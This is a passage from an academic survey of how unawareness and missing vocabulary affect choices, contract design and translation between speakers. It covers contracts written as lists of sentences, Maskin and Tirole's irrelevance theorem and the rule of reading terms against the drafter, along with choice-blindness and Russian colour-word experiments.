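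The table also shows that a description can mislead without being ambiguous. The listener understands *f* as a single act, but the wrong one, and values it at 2.2 instead of 3.4. So the width of her range is a poor measure of how much she has misunderstood. The range is more reliable in the oil example without negative prices. If the two speakers' probabilities come from the same distribution over the joint state space, the yuan speaker's probability always lies within the dollar speaker's range.

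A second-price auction is a more practical example. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so she can do no better than bid what the object is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 4 to her, but she doesn't see that her own bid has no effect on what she pays if she wins. If the next-highest bid is 2, she thinks that bidding 4 might cost her anything from 2 to 4, and bidding 3 anything from 2 to 3, so she can't rule out that bidding 3 is better. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin offer this misunderstanding as a testable explanation of why people bid too much. But under their rule she has no preference between 4 and a higher bid, just as she has none between 4 and a lower one, so the rule alone does not predict overbidding.

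Having no preference under this rule is different from the indifference that A3 requires. Suppose the magazine reader knows that the box contains a quantum computer, worth between 5 and 8. The shop then improves a conventional computer, raising its value from 5 to 5.5. A buyer who valued both machines at 5 would now choose the conventional one. Under the cautious rule, the magazine reader still has no preference, because 5.5 is within her range for the quantum computer.

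### Words without definitions

Neither model represents a listener who can use a term without having its definition. Suppose "quantum computer" means "computer with QP", as in the two-computer model. When the seller says "this is a computer with QP", the magazine reader can translate it exactly as "this is a quantum computer". Nothing is lost by the standard of Guerdjikova and colleagues, although the reader has no idea what QP is.

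The seller's definition of the term would teach her the most, but under the same standard its translation teaches her nothing. "A quantum computer is a computer with QP" is true in every state, so any sentence that is true in every state, such as "a quantum computer is a quantum computer", is an exact translation of it. This happens because the model translates all logically equivalent statements alike, whereas the awareness sets of Halpern and Piermont distinguish a term from its definition.

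Piermont and Zuazo-Garin allow a listener to treat equivalent statements differently, so she could bet differently on "quantum computer" and "computer with QP". But in their model the speaker and listener share a single set of statements, and the listener must have preferences over bets on all of them. The magazine reader would need preferences over bets on "this machine has QP", even though her language lacks that sentence. We could model her as treating it as impossible, but then a bet on it would be worthless to her, and she would have no reason to think the seller had told her anything.

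Real listeners can also keep the speaker's word instead of translating it. The magazine reader got "quantum computer" from an article this way, and she could now repeat "QP" to a friend who knows what it means. In the translation model, the listener's language is fixed, so she cannot borrow the speaker's words.

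## Can people contract over a property that neither can name?

The magazine reader wants a machine only if it has QP, but she has no word for QP. Suppose the seller has none either. They can still make the sale depend on QP if some sentence they both understand is true in exactly the states where the machine has QP. Economists usually treat a contract as a function from states to outcomes, which puts no limit on what the parties can distinguish. Halpern and Piermont treat a contract as a list of sentences, so its terms can be only as precise as the parties' language.

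### Contracts as lists of sentences

In their model, two people each own some objects, and each will use exactly one. A contract is a finite list of sentences, each paired with an allocation that specifies which object each person gets. In every state, exactly one of the sentences must be true, so the contract always settles who gets what. For example, "if the machine has P, they swap it for the money; if it does not have P, they keep what they own" is a contract with two sentences.

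A contract is articulable if both people are aware of every sentence in it. It is acceptable to a person if, in every state she considers possible, she values what she gets at least as much as the best object she already owns. It is efficient in a state if no other allocation would make one person better off there without making the other worse off.

The printed definition of acceptability contains a slip. It requires a person to want, in every state she considers possible, the object that she gets in the actual state. A buyer who gets a machine only when it is good would then have to want it even when it is bad, and the contracts in Halpern and Piermont's own examples would fail the definition.

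Even the corrected definition is strict. The model has no probabilities, so a contract is unacceptable if it leaves someone worse off in any state, however unlikely. Ordinary fire insurance would fail this test, because the owner loses the premium if there is no fire.

### The three-state example

A buyer has some money and a seller has a computer. QP is the property they may be unable to name, and Q is the concept "quantum computer" (Halpern and Piermont call these Q and QC, respectively). P is another property of computers, and R is a property that only the money has. There are three states. Halpern and Piermont give only the order of the buyer's values, and the numbers here fit that order. She values the money at 5.

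| State | The computer has | "Quantum computer" means | Is it a quantum computer? | Its value to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P and QP | P and QP | yes | 8 |
| 2 | P | P and QP | no | 2 |
| 3 | none of the properties | none of P, QP and R | yes | 2 |

The definition in state 3 is artificial, since a teapot would satisfy it. We could instead give the computer another unfamiliar property, QP′, in state 3 and let "quantum computer" mean "has QP′" there. This wouldn't change anything that follows.

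The buyer considers all three states possible. The seller can tell whether the state is 3, but cannot tell states 1 and 2 apart. He would rather have the money than the computer in every state, so both of them gain from a sale in state 1, while the buyer would lose 3 in the other two states. A contract that is acceptable to her and efficient in every state therefore has to transfer the computer in state 1 and no other. The next table lists what she ends up with under five contracts.

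| She buys the computer if | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (no condition) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| it has QP | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| it has P | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| it is a quantum computer | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| it has P and is a quantum computer | 8 | 5 | 5 |

If both parties are aware of everything, they can use the condition "it has QP". Now suppose that they are both aware of P, R and the concept but not of QP, so they cannot write that contract. Using the concept alone works in states 1 and 2, where its definition is the same, but in state 3 the buyer has to take a computer she does not want. Requiring P as well excludes state 3, and she gets exactly what she would have got from a contract on QP. (In one line of the printed example, this contract names the missing property where it should name the concept. Neither party could have written that line.)

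The buyer can also use what she knows about the definition. In states 1 and 2 every quantum computer has P, but in state 3 the one for sale does not. So she could ask for the computer only if it is a quantum computer and all quantum computers have P, with the same result.

Neither party can check whether the condition holds, because that depends on QP. Halpern and Piermont assume that someone can enforce the contract. In practice, the parties would need a court that can consult an expert who is aware of QP, much as Putnam relied on experts to identify elms.

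### When a suitable contract exists

Halpern and Piermont generalize the example in a three-part theorem. They assume that in the actual state both people are aware of the same properties and concepts, and that each considers only finitely many states possible.

- (a) If both people's values satisfy A1 and A2, some contract is articulable and efficient in the actual state and acceptable to both.
- (b) If, in addition, each person's awareness is the same in all the states that either of them considers possible, some articulable contract is efficient and acceptable in all of those states. Each of them then knows that they can realize all the gains from trade.
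- (c) If their values also satisfy A3, such a contract need not mention any concepts.

To prove this, Halpern and Piermont group the states that agree on every sentence the two people are aware of. In the example, each state forms its own group because P and the concept together distinguish all three. By A2, an object has the same value in every state within a group. We can therefore choose one allocation for each group, the one with the highest total value among those that leave nobody worse off than keeping the best object they own.

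We then need a sentence for each group. For any two groups, at least one sentence that both people are aware of is true in one and false in the other. There are finitely many groups to consider, so we can describe each one by using "and" to join the sentences that separate it from the others. A last sentence, "none of the above", covers any states that remain.

Part (b) needs a small repair because its proof leaves out some states. In a state that the buyer considers possible, the seller may consider further states possible, and these also affect whether the contract is acceptable to him there. We can add them to the list if there are finitely many.

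The proof does not use A1, and A1 alone is not enough. Suppose neither party has the term "quantum computer" but the buyer keeps her values of 8, 2 and 2. These values satisfy A1 but not A2, because she values the computer differently in states 1 and 2 although it looks the same on her lists. The parties cannot describe any difference between those two states, so any contract has the same outcome in both. Either she risks getting a computer worth 2, or they both miss the gain in state 1.

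Under A3, her values of 8 and 2 in states 1 and 2 are also impossible, since P is the only property on her list for the computer in both. She could value it at 6 in both states and at 2 in state 3, and the contract would then only need to specify that the computer has P. More generally, under A3 an object changes in value only when the properties she is aware of change, and she can describe any such change with those properties. This is little reason to favour A3, since concepts are useless to this buyer only because she ignores the information they provide.

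The theorem guarantees that a contract exists, but the parties may not want to write it. If a machine may or may not have each of ten properties, the contract may have to describe 1,024 groups of states, and the model doesn't include the cost of writing it.

### When the parties know different words

Halpern and Piermont defend the assumption of equal awareness by pointing out that both parties have read the contract. They also show that the theorem can fail without it, using a counterexample in which each person cares about a property that the other is unaware of. For example, suppose Ann owns a painting and Bob owns a watch, and each values the other's object at 5. Ann values the painting at 8 if it has property F and at 2 otherwise, and Bob values the watch at 8 if it has property G and at 2 otherwise. Ann is unaware of G, and Bob is unaware of F.

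| State | Painting | Watch | Who gains from a swap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | has F | lacks G | only Bob |
| 2 | lacks F | lacks G | both |
| 3 | lacks F | has G | only Ann |

Neither Ann nor Bob knows which state is actual. They should swap only in state 2. But the only property they are both aware of is one the painting always has and the watch never has, so it does not distinguish the states. Ann could distinguish state 1 from the other two, and Bob could distinguish state 3, but neither could write the whole contract.

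If Ann mentions F in a draft, Bob will become aware of it, so she may prefer to leave out a clause about F. Halpern and Piermont think that differences in awareness help explain why contract disputes and litigation are so common. When people are merely uncertain, they can foresee the circumstances in which one of them would break the agreement, and can change its terms accordingly.

Ann and Bob would not need a shared vocabulary if each were going to learn about their own object before the swap. They could agree to swap unless one of them objects. Ann would object in state 1 and Bob in state 3. This agreement is not a contract in Halpern and Piermont's sense, because its outcome depends on what the parties later do.

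### Writing down payoffs instead

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that if the parties can foresee their possible payoffs, they can write a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. They reason that the parties ultimately care only about payoffs. Their argument challenges economists who explain the gaps in real contracts, as many often do, by the difficulty of foreseeing or describing everything that might happen.

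In a simple case, only one design of a good will be worth anything to the buyer, and nobody can describe it in advance. The parties agree that the seller will later describe a good, and that the buyer will either accept it and pay its full value or reject it and pay nothing. The seller earns money only by offering the right design. This contract gives the seller the whole gain from the trade, but the parties can divide it however they like with a payment at signing.

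In the general case, the parties number their future options without saying what they are, and list the payoffs each one might bring. The contract specifies which numbered option to carry out for each possible list of payoffs. When the options become known, a "deciphering key" matches the numbers to actions. But the court cannot observe the payoffs or the key, so the contract needs a procedure that makes lying about them unprofitable. One version of this procedure uses large fines.

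1. One party announces which actions are possible, what each is worth to both parties, and which action each number stands for.
2. If the other party accepts, they carry out the action that the contract prescribes for those payoffs.
3. If he challenges her announcement, she pays him a large fine and they test the claim he disputes.

If the parties dispute which actions are possible, a court can check. The challenger can test what an action is worth to the person who made the announcement by offering her a choice between the action and a sum of money. Suppose the buyer announces that a machine worth 8 to her is worth only 6. The seller offers her the machine or 7 in cash. She takes the machine, which she would not do if she valued it at 6. If she had said 10, he could have offered 9 in cash, and she would have taken the money.

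An honest buyer never gives herself away like this, and a challenger who fails pays a fine twice as large as the one he received. If he disputes her account of *his* payoffs, he gives up the fine he received and states the payoffs himself, and she can then test him in the same way. If the fines are large enough, neither gains by lying.

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains why knowing the payoffs can be enough even when the parties have to invest before they trade. The seller does research that raises the good's value *v* to the buyer, and the buyer develops a component that lowers the seller's production cost *c*. They agree on the price

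*p* = *v* + *c* + *k*,

where *k* is a constant. Suppose *v* = 20, *c* = 6 and *k* = −12, the research costs 4 and the component costs 2. The price is then 14, and each party gains 4. If further research raises *v* by 1, the price also rises by 1, so the seller receives the whole benefit of his research. If the buyer lowers *c* by 1, the price falls by 1. Each of them therefore invests exactly as much as is worthwhile, although the price formula mentions nothing about what the good is like.

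Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem gives conditions under which people who cannot describe the states do as well as people who can. The parties must agree on the probabilities of the possible payoffs, and both must learn the state later. The court must be able to verify which actions are feasible. The contract must treat two states alike if they differ only in features that do not affect anyone's preferences.

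That last condition can fail. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a worker makes a widget that comes out blue if he worked hard and red if he did not. Nobody cares about the colour. If the parties can foresee the colours, they can agree that he gets paid only for a blue widget, and he bears no risk. Otherwise, they have to tie his pay to the widget's quality, which also depends on luck. A later announcement cannot replace the colour, because everyone's preferences are the same after a blue widget as after a red one of equal quality. QP might matter in this way even to a buyer with no interest in it, if it is evidence of the seller's effort.

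### Can the parties stick to the procedure?

When a challenge fails, the challenger pays a fine to a third party. The two contracting parties would then rather renegotiate and split the fine between themselves. But if the challenged party gets a share, she may want a justified challenge to fail. The 1999 models of Segal and of Hart and Moore assume that the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, and in them this procedure achieves little or nothing.

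Maskin and Tirole question the assumption. The parties could register their contract publicly and add a clause under which either party who produces evidence of a second contract collects a large penalty from the other. Each would then be tempted to report any secret deal.

They also show that renegotiation does little harm if the parties dislike risk. In Maskin's simplified version, a challenger who fails faces a gamble instead of a fine. He has an equal chance of paying the other party a sum *g* or receiving *g* from her. If she is indifferent to risk, the gamble is worth nothing to her, so she has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. A large enough *g* deters him as well as a fine would, provided he dislikes risk.

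I find the theorem convincing as a criticism of models in which people calculate their future payoffs perfectly but cannot describe anything that produces them. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) likewise sees a tension between assuming rationality and assuming such transaction costs. I find the theorem less convincing about actual contracts. Maskin concedes that expecting people to forecast their payoffs may be too much, and suggests that limits on rationality may better explain incomplete contracts.

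### Would it work for the magazine reader?

She seems able to foresee her payoffs. She can think that a machine may turn out to be worth 8 or 2 to her without having a word for the property that makes the difference.

She also has to find out which it is, and whether she can do so in time depends on the property. Suppose she can detect QP by using the machine, because a machine with QP finishes in an hour a job that takes other machines a week. Then she needs only a right to return the machine. In state 1 she keeps it, and in states 2 and 3 she returns it for a refund, so she ends up with 8, 5 and 5, as under the best contract in the three-state example. But if QP will matter only for a problem she will meet in ten years, she will not discover its absence before the return period ends. In that case the condition "it has P and is a quantum computer" still protects her, provided a court can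 apply it.

A further difficulty is that the seller in the three-state example knows more than the buyer from the start, since he can tell whether the state is 3. Maskin and Tirole assume that the parties assign the same probabilities when they sign. They conjecture that their result still holds if the parties learn different things after signing, but that conjecture does not cover a seller who already knows more.

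She may also be unable to use the threat that keeps the other party honest, which is to prove that he left a feasible action out of his announcement. If the machine is already in the shop, she can point to it. But if the seller still has to build it and doesn't announce that he could build one with QP, she can prove the omission only by producing that action, which she cannot describe. Maskin and Tirole also have a shorter procedure that relies on the same threat, in which one party proposes a single action and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure.

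### Events that no finite description captures

A better-informed buyer could have used the word "QP", but learning more words would not let parties contract over the events studied in *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2006). Everyone understands these events and knows their probabilities and consequences, but every finite description leaves out features that materially affect the parties' expected utilities.

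Suppose Ann earns 3 and Bob earns 1 if an event happens, and the reverse if it does not, with both outcomes equally likely. If they could describe the event, they would agree to even out their incomes to 2 each. Now suppose that the chance of the event stays at one half whatever finite list of features they learn about. Any contract they can write depends only on such a list, so its payments are as unrelated to their incomes as a bet on a coin toss. If Ann pays Bob 1 on heads and he pays her 1 on tails, she ends up with 0, 2, 2 or 4 instead of 1 or 3. Her average income is still 2, but her risk is greater. In the insurance problem that Al-Najjar and colleagues analyse, when such an event is the only uncertainty, no finite contract is better than having none.

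A concept, as Halpern and Piermont use the term, would not help Ann and Bob, because it is defined by a finite combination of properties, and that definition is already a finite description. They would need a new basic property, like the term for the even-numbered machines. The problem cannot arise in Halpern and Piermont's theorem, because the parties consider only finitely many states, and a single sentence can separate any two groups of them.

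Contracts about payoffs may fail here too. Maskin and Tirole's tests rely on observing people's choices. If Ann's attitude to further gains and losses does not depend on her income, she makes the same choices whether she has earned 3 or 1, so these tests cannot reveal which she earned. Maskin and Tirole give an insurance example of this kind, in which being unable to describe the options in advance does make the parties worse off.

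### Reading words against the person who wrote them

Often only one party lacks the words, and the other drafts the contract. Courts commonly interpret ambiguous terms against the drafter, especially in insurance. Board and Chung use their object-based models to justify this rule in a paper in the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design.

They suppose that society has two ways of reading each predicate. The insurer has drafted the policy. Under the usual rule, she has to pay if the condition in the policy holds on *either* reading. Under the opposite rule, which favours the drafter, she has to pay only if it holds on *both*. Suppose everyone agrees that a basement full of water is flooded, but people disagree about one that is merely wet:

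| The policy pays if the basement is | Read against the insurer, it pays when the basement is | Read in her favour, it pays when the basement is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| flooded | full of water or wet | full of water |
| not flooded | wet | never |

If the owner loses money only when the basement is full of water, the rule that favours the insurer allows exact cover and the usual rule does not. The reverse is true if he loses money only when it is wet. Board and Chung prove that this symmetry is general. If a policy can cover a set of states under one rule, the parties can cover all the other states under the opposite rule by negating the condition. Ambiguity alone therefore gives no reason to read terms against the drafter.

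They also reject the traditional argument, which goes back at least to Francis Bacon, that the rule encourages drafters to write clearly. A clearer policy is worth more to the customer, so the insurer can charge more for it under either rule.

Unawareness changes this conclusion only if the customer is still unaware after reading the policy. If he had forgotten about basements, the policy reminds him, and the rules are equally good again. But a pet insurance policy may cover balanoposthitis and not tracheobronchitis, and most owners know no more about either disease after reading it. Such an owner cannot compare the two diseases, but he can work out that an insurer who knows this will cover whichever costs her less.

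In the worst case, the insurer can take any policy that does not pay in every state, swap the names in it for others, and get a policy that never pays. Customers who cannot tell the names apart then get no insurance in equilibrium. Reading terms against the insurer makes this less likely, because it never reduces the set of states in which a policy pays. In one of Board and Chung's examples, two policies look the same to a customer who suffers a loss only in state 1. If terms are read against the insurer, one policy pays in state 1 and the other pays in both states, so the insurer offers the first, which costs it less, and the customer is fully covered. If terms are read in the insurer's favor, one policy never pays and the other pays only in state 2, so neither covers his loss.

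The pet owner is unaware of objects (the diseases), and Board and Chung leave unawareness of properties as a possible extension. But we can apply the rule to the magazine reader. Suppose the seller's own form promises a refund if the machine "is not a quantum computer", and experts disagree about whether the term requires QP or QP′. A court would interpret the promise against the seller, so the reader would get a refund if the machine lacked either property. She could therefore return any machine without QP, but also some that have it. If she had drafted the condition, the court would interpret it against her, and she would have to keep any machine with QP or QP′.

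### Vague conditions

Even a court that knows exactly what "quantum computer" means may have to rule on a machine that is a quantum computer only to some degree. Neither "it is a quantum computer" nor "it is not" is then completely true, so the contract doesn't determine who gets what.

Piermont (2026), in *Vague Preferences and Contracts*, models people who choose between acts that depend on vague statements. He identifies from their choices how true they believe each statement to be, then has them build contracts out of the statements. The outcome depends on what kinds of contract they can write, but under mild conditions the distortions due to vagueness disappear as the cost of writing complex contracts goes to zero. Suzuki models contracts with predicate logic and finds, less optimistically, that imprecision can persist even when writing costs almost nothing.

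Low drafting costs can help people whose words are vague, because they can add clauses. But if a buyer and seller have neither the word "QP" nor the term "quantum computer", their contract has the same outcome in states 1 and 2, however many clauses they add.

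## What behaviour would show that someone values a property she cannot name?

Someone who watches the magazine reader buy the quantum computer *q* instead of the conventional computer *c* cannot tell why. She may want *q* for a property she can name, such as its speed at factoring, or for QP, which she cannot name. She may also be copying another customer, or picking at random. Watching her choose again would help rule out chance, but the other three explanations can produce the same choices.

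*Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) proves that an observer who sees only how a person ranks a set of options cannot tell whether she is aware of every option there is or has never heard of an option outside the set. This holds for any ranking that is transitive and puts each option at least as high as itself. The observer cannot ask her about the missing option either, because the question would make her aware of it.

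### Paying to wait

The difference can appear when people decide whether to commit themselves in advance. In Piermont's example, Hal's mother will buy him a new phone in six months, but he has to tell her today which one to get. If he knows all the phones but not their future prices, he can leave instructions that depend on the prices. Piermont calls a full set of such instructions a contingent plan. If Hal has never heard of phone *z*, but suspects that something better than phones *x* and *y* may turn up, no plan he can write will get it for him.

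Suppose Hal values *x* at 4, *y* at 5 and *z* at 8, and *z* has an even chance of being on sale. If he has heard of *z*, the plan "buy *z* if it is on sale, and otherwise *y*" is worth 6.5 to him. Waiting is worth the same, so he has no reason to pay to wait. Now suppose he has not heard of *z*, but thinks there is an even chance that he will hear of some phone worth 8. His best plan is "buy *y*", which is worth 5. Waiting is worth 6.5, so he would pay up to 1.5 to wait.

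The theorems themselves do without probabilities. A plan is acceptable to Hal if, in every state he considers possible, it gives him an available phone and he will not know by then of another available phone that he likes better. With finitely many states, Piermont claims that:

- someone who is aware of every option always has an acceptable plan;
- someone who is not may find every plan unacceptable;
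- someone who finds every plan unacceptable knows that she may be unaware of an option.

A person who would rather pay than commit to any plan thinks she may be missing something. She may be wrong, because she could already be aware of every option without knowing it.

The example printed for the second claim contradicts the third claim and needs a small correction. The person has not heard of the extra option in the actual state, but she has in one of the states she considers possible. She finds every plan unacceptable, even though in each state she considers possible she is aware of everything that exists there. The contradiction disappears if she hears of the option only later, as Hal does.

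Piermont also describes how to collect the evidence without mentioning any unfamiliar product. The observer asks her for a plan and the smallest payment that would make her commit to it. He then draws an amount at random. If it is at least the payment she named, she receives the amount drawn and has to follow the plan. Otherwise she waits. She gains nothing by misstating her price, and someone with an acceptable plan will ask for zero.

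The wish to wait can also affect what other people tell her. In another of Piermont's examples, an employer knows of a work method that a worker has never heard of. In one of two equally likely states, using it would make the worker better off by 1 and the employer by 2. But if the employer mentions it, the worker will suspect that there are other good opportunities he has not heard of, and will demand more before he commits. The employer earns 3 on average by keeping quiet and at most 2.5 by speaking up. Piermont proves that if an accepted contract omits an option that both parties prefer in the same states, the worker must suspect that he is unaware of something. An observer can use this sign only if he knows about the omitted option himself.

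### When the missing thing is a property

The magazine reader has heard of both machines and is missing only a property. People in Piermont's model can be unaware of objects but never of properties, and they can use sentences about their own preferences as conditions in a plan. She could therefore write "if I then prefer *q* to *c*, buy *q*; otherwise buy *c*". This plan gives her whatever she would have chosen after waiting, so she would never pay to wait. Hal cannot write a plan like this, because it would have to name the phone his mother should buy.

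We can adapt the test by excluding conditions about her later preferences and allowing any condition that an expert could check. Suppose *c* is worth 5 to her, *q* is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2, and she will find out which within six months. Waiting reduces the value she gets by 0.5.

| What decides the value of *q* | Her best plan | Value of the plan | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
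| Whether it runs software she already owns | Buy *q* if it runs the software; otherwise buy *c* | 6.5 | 6 |
| Whether it has QP | Buy *q*, or buy *c* | 5 | 6 |

She is just as uncertain in both cases, but she pays to wait only when she cannot state the condition. An expert who is aware of QP could write "buy *q* if it has QP", so would not pay to wait either.

This version has two weaknesses. She may also pay to wait because of something she can describe but no expert can check, such as how much she will enjoy using the machine. Piermont concedes a similar point about contracts, that people who fear a court will not enforce their plans may prefer to delay even when they are fully aware. The more serious weakness is that the test misses someone who confidently values the unnamed property. If she is sure that whatever makes a computer quantum is worth having, "buy *q*" is an acceptable plan,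 and she will not pay to wait. The test can detect her only if she is unsure how much the property will matter to her.

### Keeping options open

The economist David Kreps suggested in 1979 that people who know their picture of the future is incomplete will want flexibility. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, explain the idea with menus, sets of options from which a person will choose later. Someone who prefers the menu {*q*, *c*} to {*q*}, and {*q*} to {*c*}, must think she might end up wanting *c*.

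But she may know exactly what would make her want it. Before subtracting the cost of waiting, the menu {*q*, *c*} is worth 6.5 to the buyer in either row of the table, while each machine alone is worth 5. Piermont proves that any preference satisfying Kreps's axioms could belong to someone who is fully aware. According to Epstein and colleagues, Kreps suggested in 1992 that choices between menus cannot reveal whether a person foresees the circumstances she is preparing for.

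Epstein and colleagues look for a more specific sign, a preference for tossing a coin between two options over choosing either one. Suppose the buyer thinks that details she cannot describe make *q* worth 8 and *c* worth 2, or the reverse, and she has no idea how likely either case is. If she judges each machine by its worst case, she values both at 2. Tossing a coin between them is worth 5 on average whichever way the details turn out, so she would rather toss the coin than choose either machine. If she instead gave each case a probability of one half, she would value all three options at 5 and have no reason to toss the coin.

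They add a refinement that fits the magazine reader. If she expects to learn the missing details before her final choice, she can take the machine that turns out to be worth 8, and a coin toss on the menu adds nothing. If she expects that she still won't know them, she will pay to have a coin toss added. Paying for it suggests that she does not expect to understand the difference in time.

Walker and Dietz (2012), in *A Representation Result for Choice under Conscious Unawareness*, propose another sign. An oil trader would rather bet on a racehorse winning than on her oil contracts paying more than $1.1 million. She would also rather bet against the horse than against the contracts paying that much. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that the horse's victory is more likely than the high payout and the second implies that it is less likely. Walker and Dietz explain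 that the trader prefers bets she understands. She thinks the race depends only on whether the horse has recovered from tendinitis, but she knows that the price of oil depends on many things she has not thought of.

Neither the coin toss nor the trader's bets point specifically to unawareness. People often show the same caution about drawing a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, although they can describe every possible mix.

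### Betting on one drug and taking another

Karni and Vierø look for awareness of unawareness in choices among things that people can describe. A patient is choosing between an established drug and a new one, and the only results she knows of are success and failure. She also compares two bets, one on each drug. Each bet gives her the good result if that drug would succeed and the bad result otherwise, and its description mentions nothing else. If she had only success and failure in mind, she would value a bet on a drug the same as taking it.

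Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and she fears that the new drug might have an effect nobody has heard of, which she values at −4:

| Drug | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Chance of something new | Value of the bet | Value of taking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

She bets on the new drug but takes the established one. If she were excited about the unknown instead of afraid of it, she might bet on the established drug but take the new one. From these choices, the observer learns whether she is afraid of the unknown or excited about it, without asking her to value "something unheard of", an option nobody could deliver if nothing unheard of occurred.

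The observer could offer the magazine reader bets on whether each machine passes each test she can describe. If she thinks *q* and *c* equally likely to pass each one and still pays more for *q*, something outside her tests matters to her. This is closer to what we want than paying to wait, because it works even if she is confident about *q*. But the observer needs a complete list of her tests. If she likes the colour of *q* and nobody offers a bet on colour, she will seem to value something she cannot name.

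Karni and Vierø give everything unknown the same value, so two treatments with the same chances of success, failure and something new should be equally good. Vierø tests this with an example in which two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions and differ only in name. A person prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second, because she expects a pleasant surprise from the first and an unpleasant one from the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that she prefers vaccine to no vaccine and also no vaccine to vaccine, which looks irrational.

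More generally, suppose two options have the same known result in every state but one, and in that state both lead to something unknown. If she strictly prefers one option, she must be thinking of at least two different unknowns. The test cannot show whether she is thinking of more than two, because an unknown worth 5 affects her choices in the same way as an even chance of one worth 8 and one worth 2. Any unknown of intermediate value can be replaced by a gamble between the best and the worst. The test also works only if the observer's descriptions are complete. If the buyer prefers the first vaccine because her neighbours had it, she is imitating them, and the observer should have included this fact about the neighbours in the description.

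### Asking for reasons

Psychological experiments give good reason to distrust what an observer might conclude from asking her why she wants *q*. If she mentions fast factoring, the observer might conclude that she values a property she can name, and if she cannot give a reason, that she lacks the words for it.

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. Every participant surely had the expression "on the right" and could have named this cause, so the study is not evidence that people value something they cannot name.

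Asking people to explain a preference can also change it. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991 that students who analysed their reasons before rating strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated them. The first group may have concentrated on qualities that were easy to put into words and neglected the others. Or they may have had suitable words for those other qualities but chosen the wrong words. Either way, an experimenter should record what people choose before asking them to explain it.

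In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, and then asked them to explain the choice. In some trials, the experimenter first used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps, and in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they had not made (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*).

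Other experimenters also find few immediate reports, but many more later. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version in which 32 people in Singapore immediately reported 16.9% of swaps. By the end, after a general question about any problems, three quarters of them had reported at least one. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 119 people reported 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% by the end. Detection also varied with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones.

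Grassi and colleagues tested whether people notice swaps and keep quiet about them. In two experiments, 64 participants chose the more beautiful of two pictures in 30 trials. In eight of these trials, the computer then showed them the wrong picture as their choice. Many participants who had said nothing at the time could identify swapped trials afterwards. Participants' pupils also widened more after a swap, whether or not they reported it. This widening is weaker evidence than the later reports, because pupils might react to a mismatch that a person has not consciously noticed. Still, the results make it hard to treat silence as a sign that people do not know what they chose.

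Choice blindness experiments reveal even less about missing words, because people have plenty of words for faces and used them to explain why they had picked a photograph they had not chosen. The experiments do show that a fluent reason may have had nothing to do with the choice. If the magazine reader mentions fast factoring, that may not be why she wants *q*.

### Two words for blue

Other research compares people who have a word for a property with people who lack one. Russian has no single word for all blues and requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares at a time and asked which of the bottom two matched the top one. They analysed results from 21 people in each group.

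When the two blues were similar, Russian speakers answered 124 milliseconds faster if Russian had a different word for each than if one word covered both. The advantage disappeared when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. English speakers had no such advantage. This suggests that Russian speakers were using the words while they compared the colours.

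English speakers nevertheless chose the right square 96.5% of the time, and Russian speakers 95.7%. So people can see a difference between two blues without having a separate basic word for each. The English speakers also had a way to express the difference. When Winawer and colleagues asked them to sort the colours into "light blue" and "dark blue", they drew the line in almost the same place as the Russian speakers did. The study compares a single word with a two-word phrase, which is very different from comparing a buyer who has "QP" with one who has no expression for the property.

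The speed effect is also in doubt. Russian speakers were less accurate with similar blues on opposite sides of the boundary (87%) than with those on the same side (93%), so they may have traded some accuracy for speed. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the matching task with more trials for each pair of colours and found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two Russian blues. In a second experiment, Russian speakers did have an advantage at the boundary between light blue and green.

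Martinovic and colleagues point out that dark blues are harder to tell apart than light ones on a light background. Because the Russian speakers in the earlier study were slower overall, their slow answers to the dark pairs could have made their answers at the boundary look fast. Martinovic and colleagues' first experiment had only 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls, and it was not an exact replication because their monitor could show only 15 of the original 20 colours. Still, it makes the original result an unsafe basis for claims about vocabulary and perception, let alone about preference.

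### A test of the three principles

Paying to wait does not distinguish between A1, A2 and A3, because these principles restrict what the machines are worth to her now, and she waits because of what they may be worth to her once she has learned more. Vierø's comparison comes closest to telling the principles apart, because it tests whether someone prefers one of two things with the same description. An experimenter would also have to control which words people have.

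An experimenter could test this with pairs of sealed devices that differ in one hidden feature. Everyone sees the same list of named features for both devices in a pair. One group can tell the devices apart only by their serial numbers. A second group also learns that some devices are "velms" and that an unexplained feature makes them velms. A third group is also told what the feature is. The experimenter assigns serial numbers and positions at random. Participants then privately state what they would pay for each device, without seeing prices or other people's choices.

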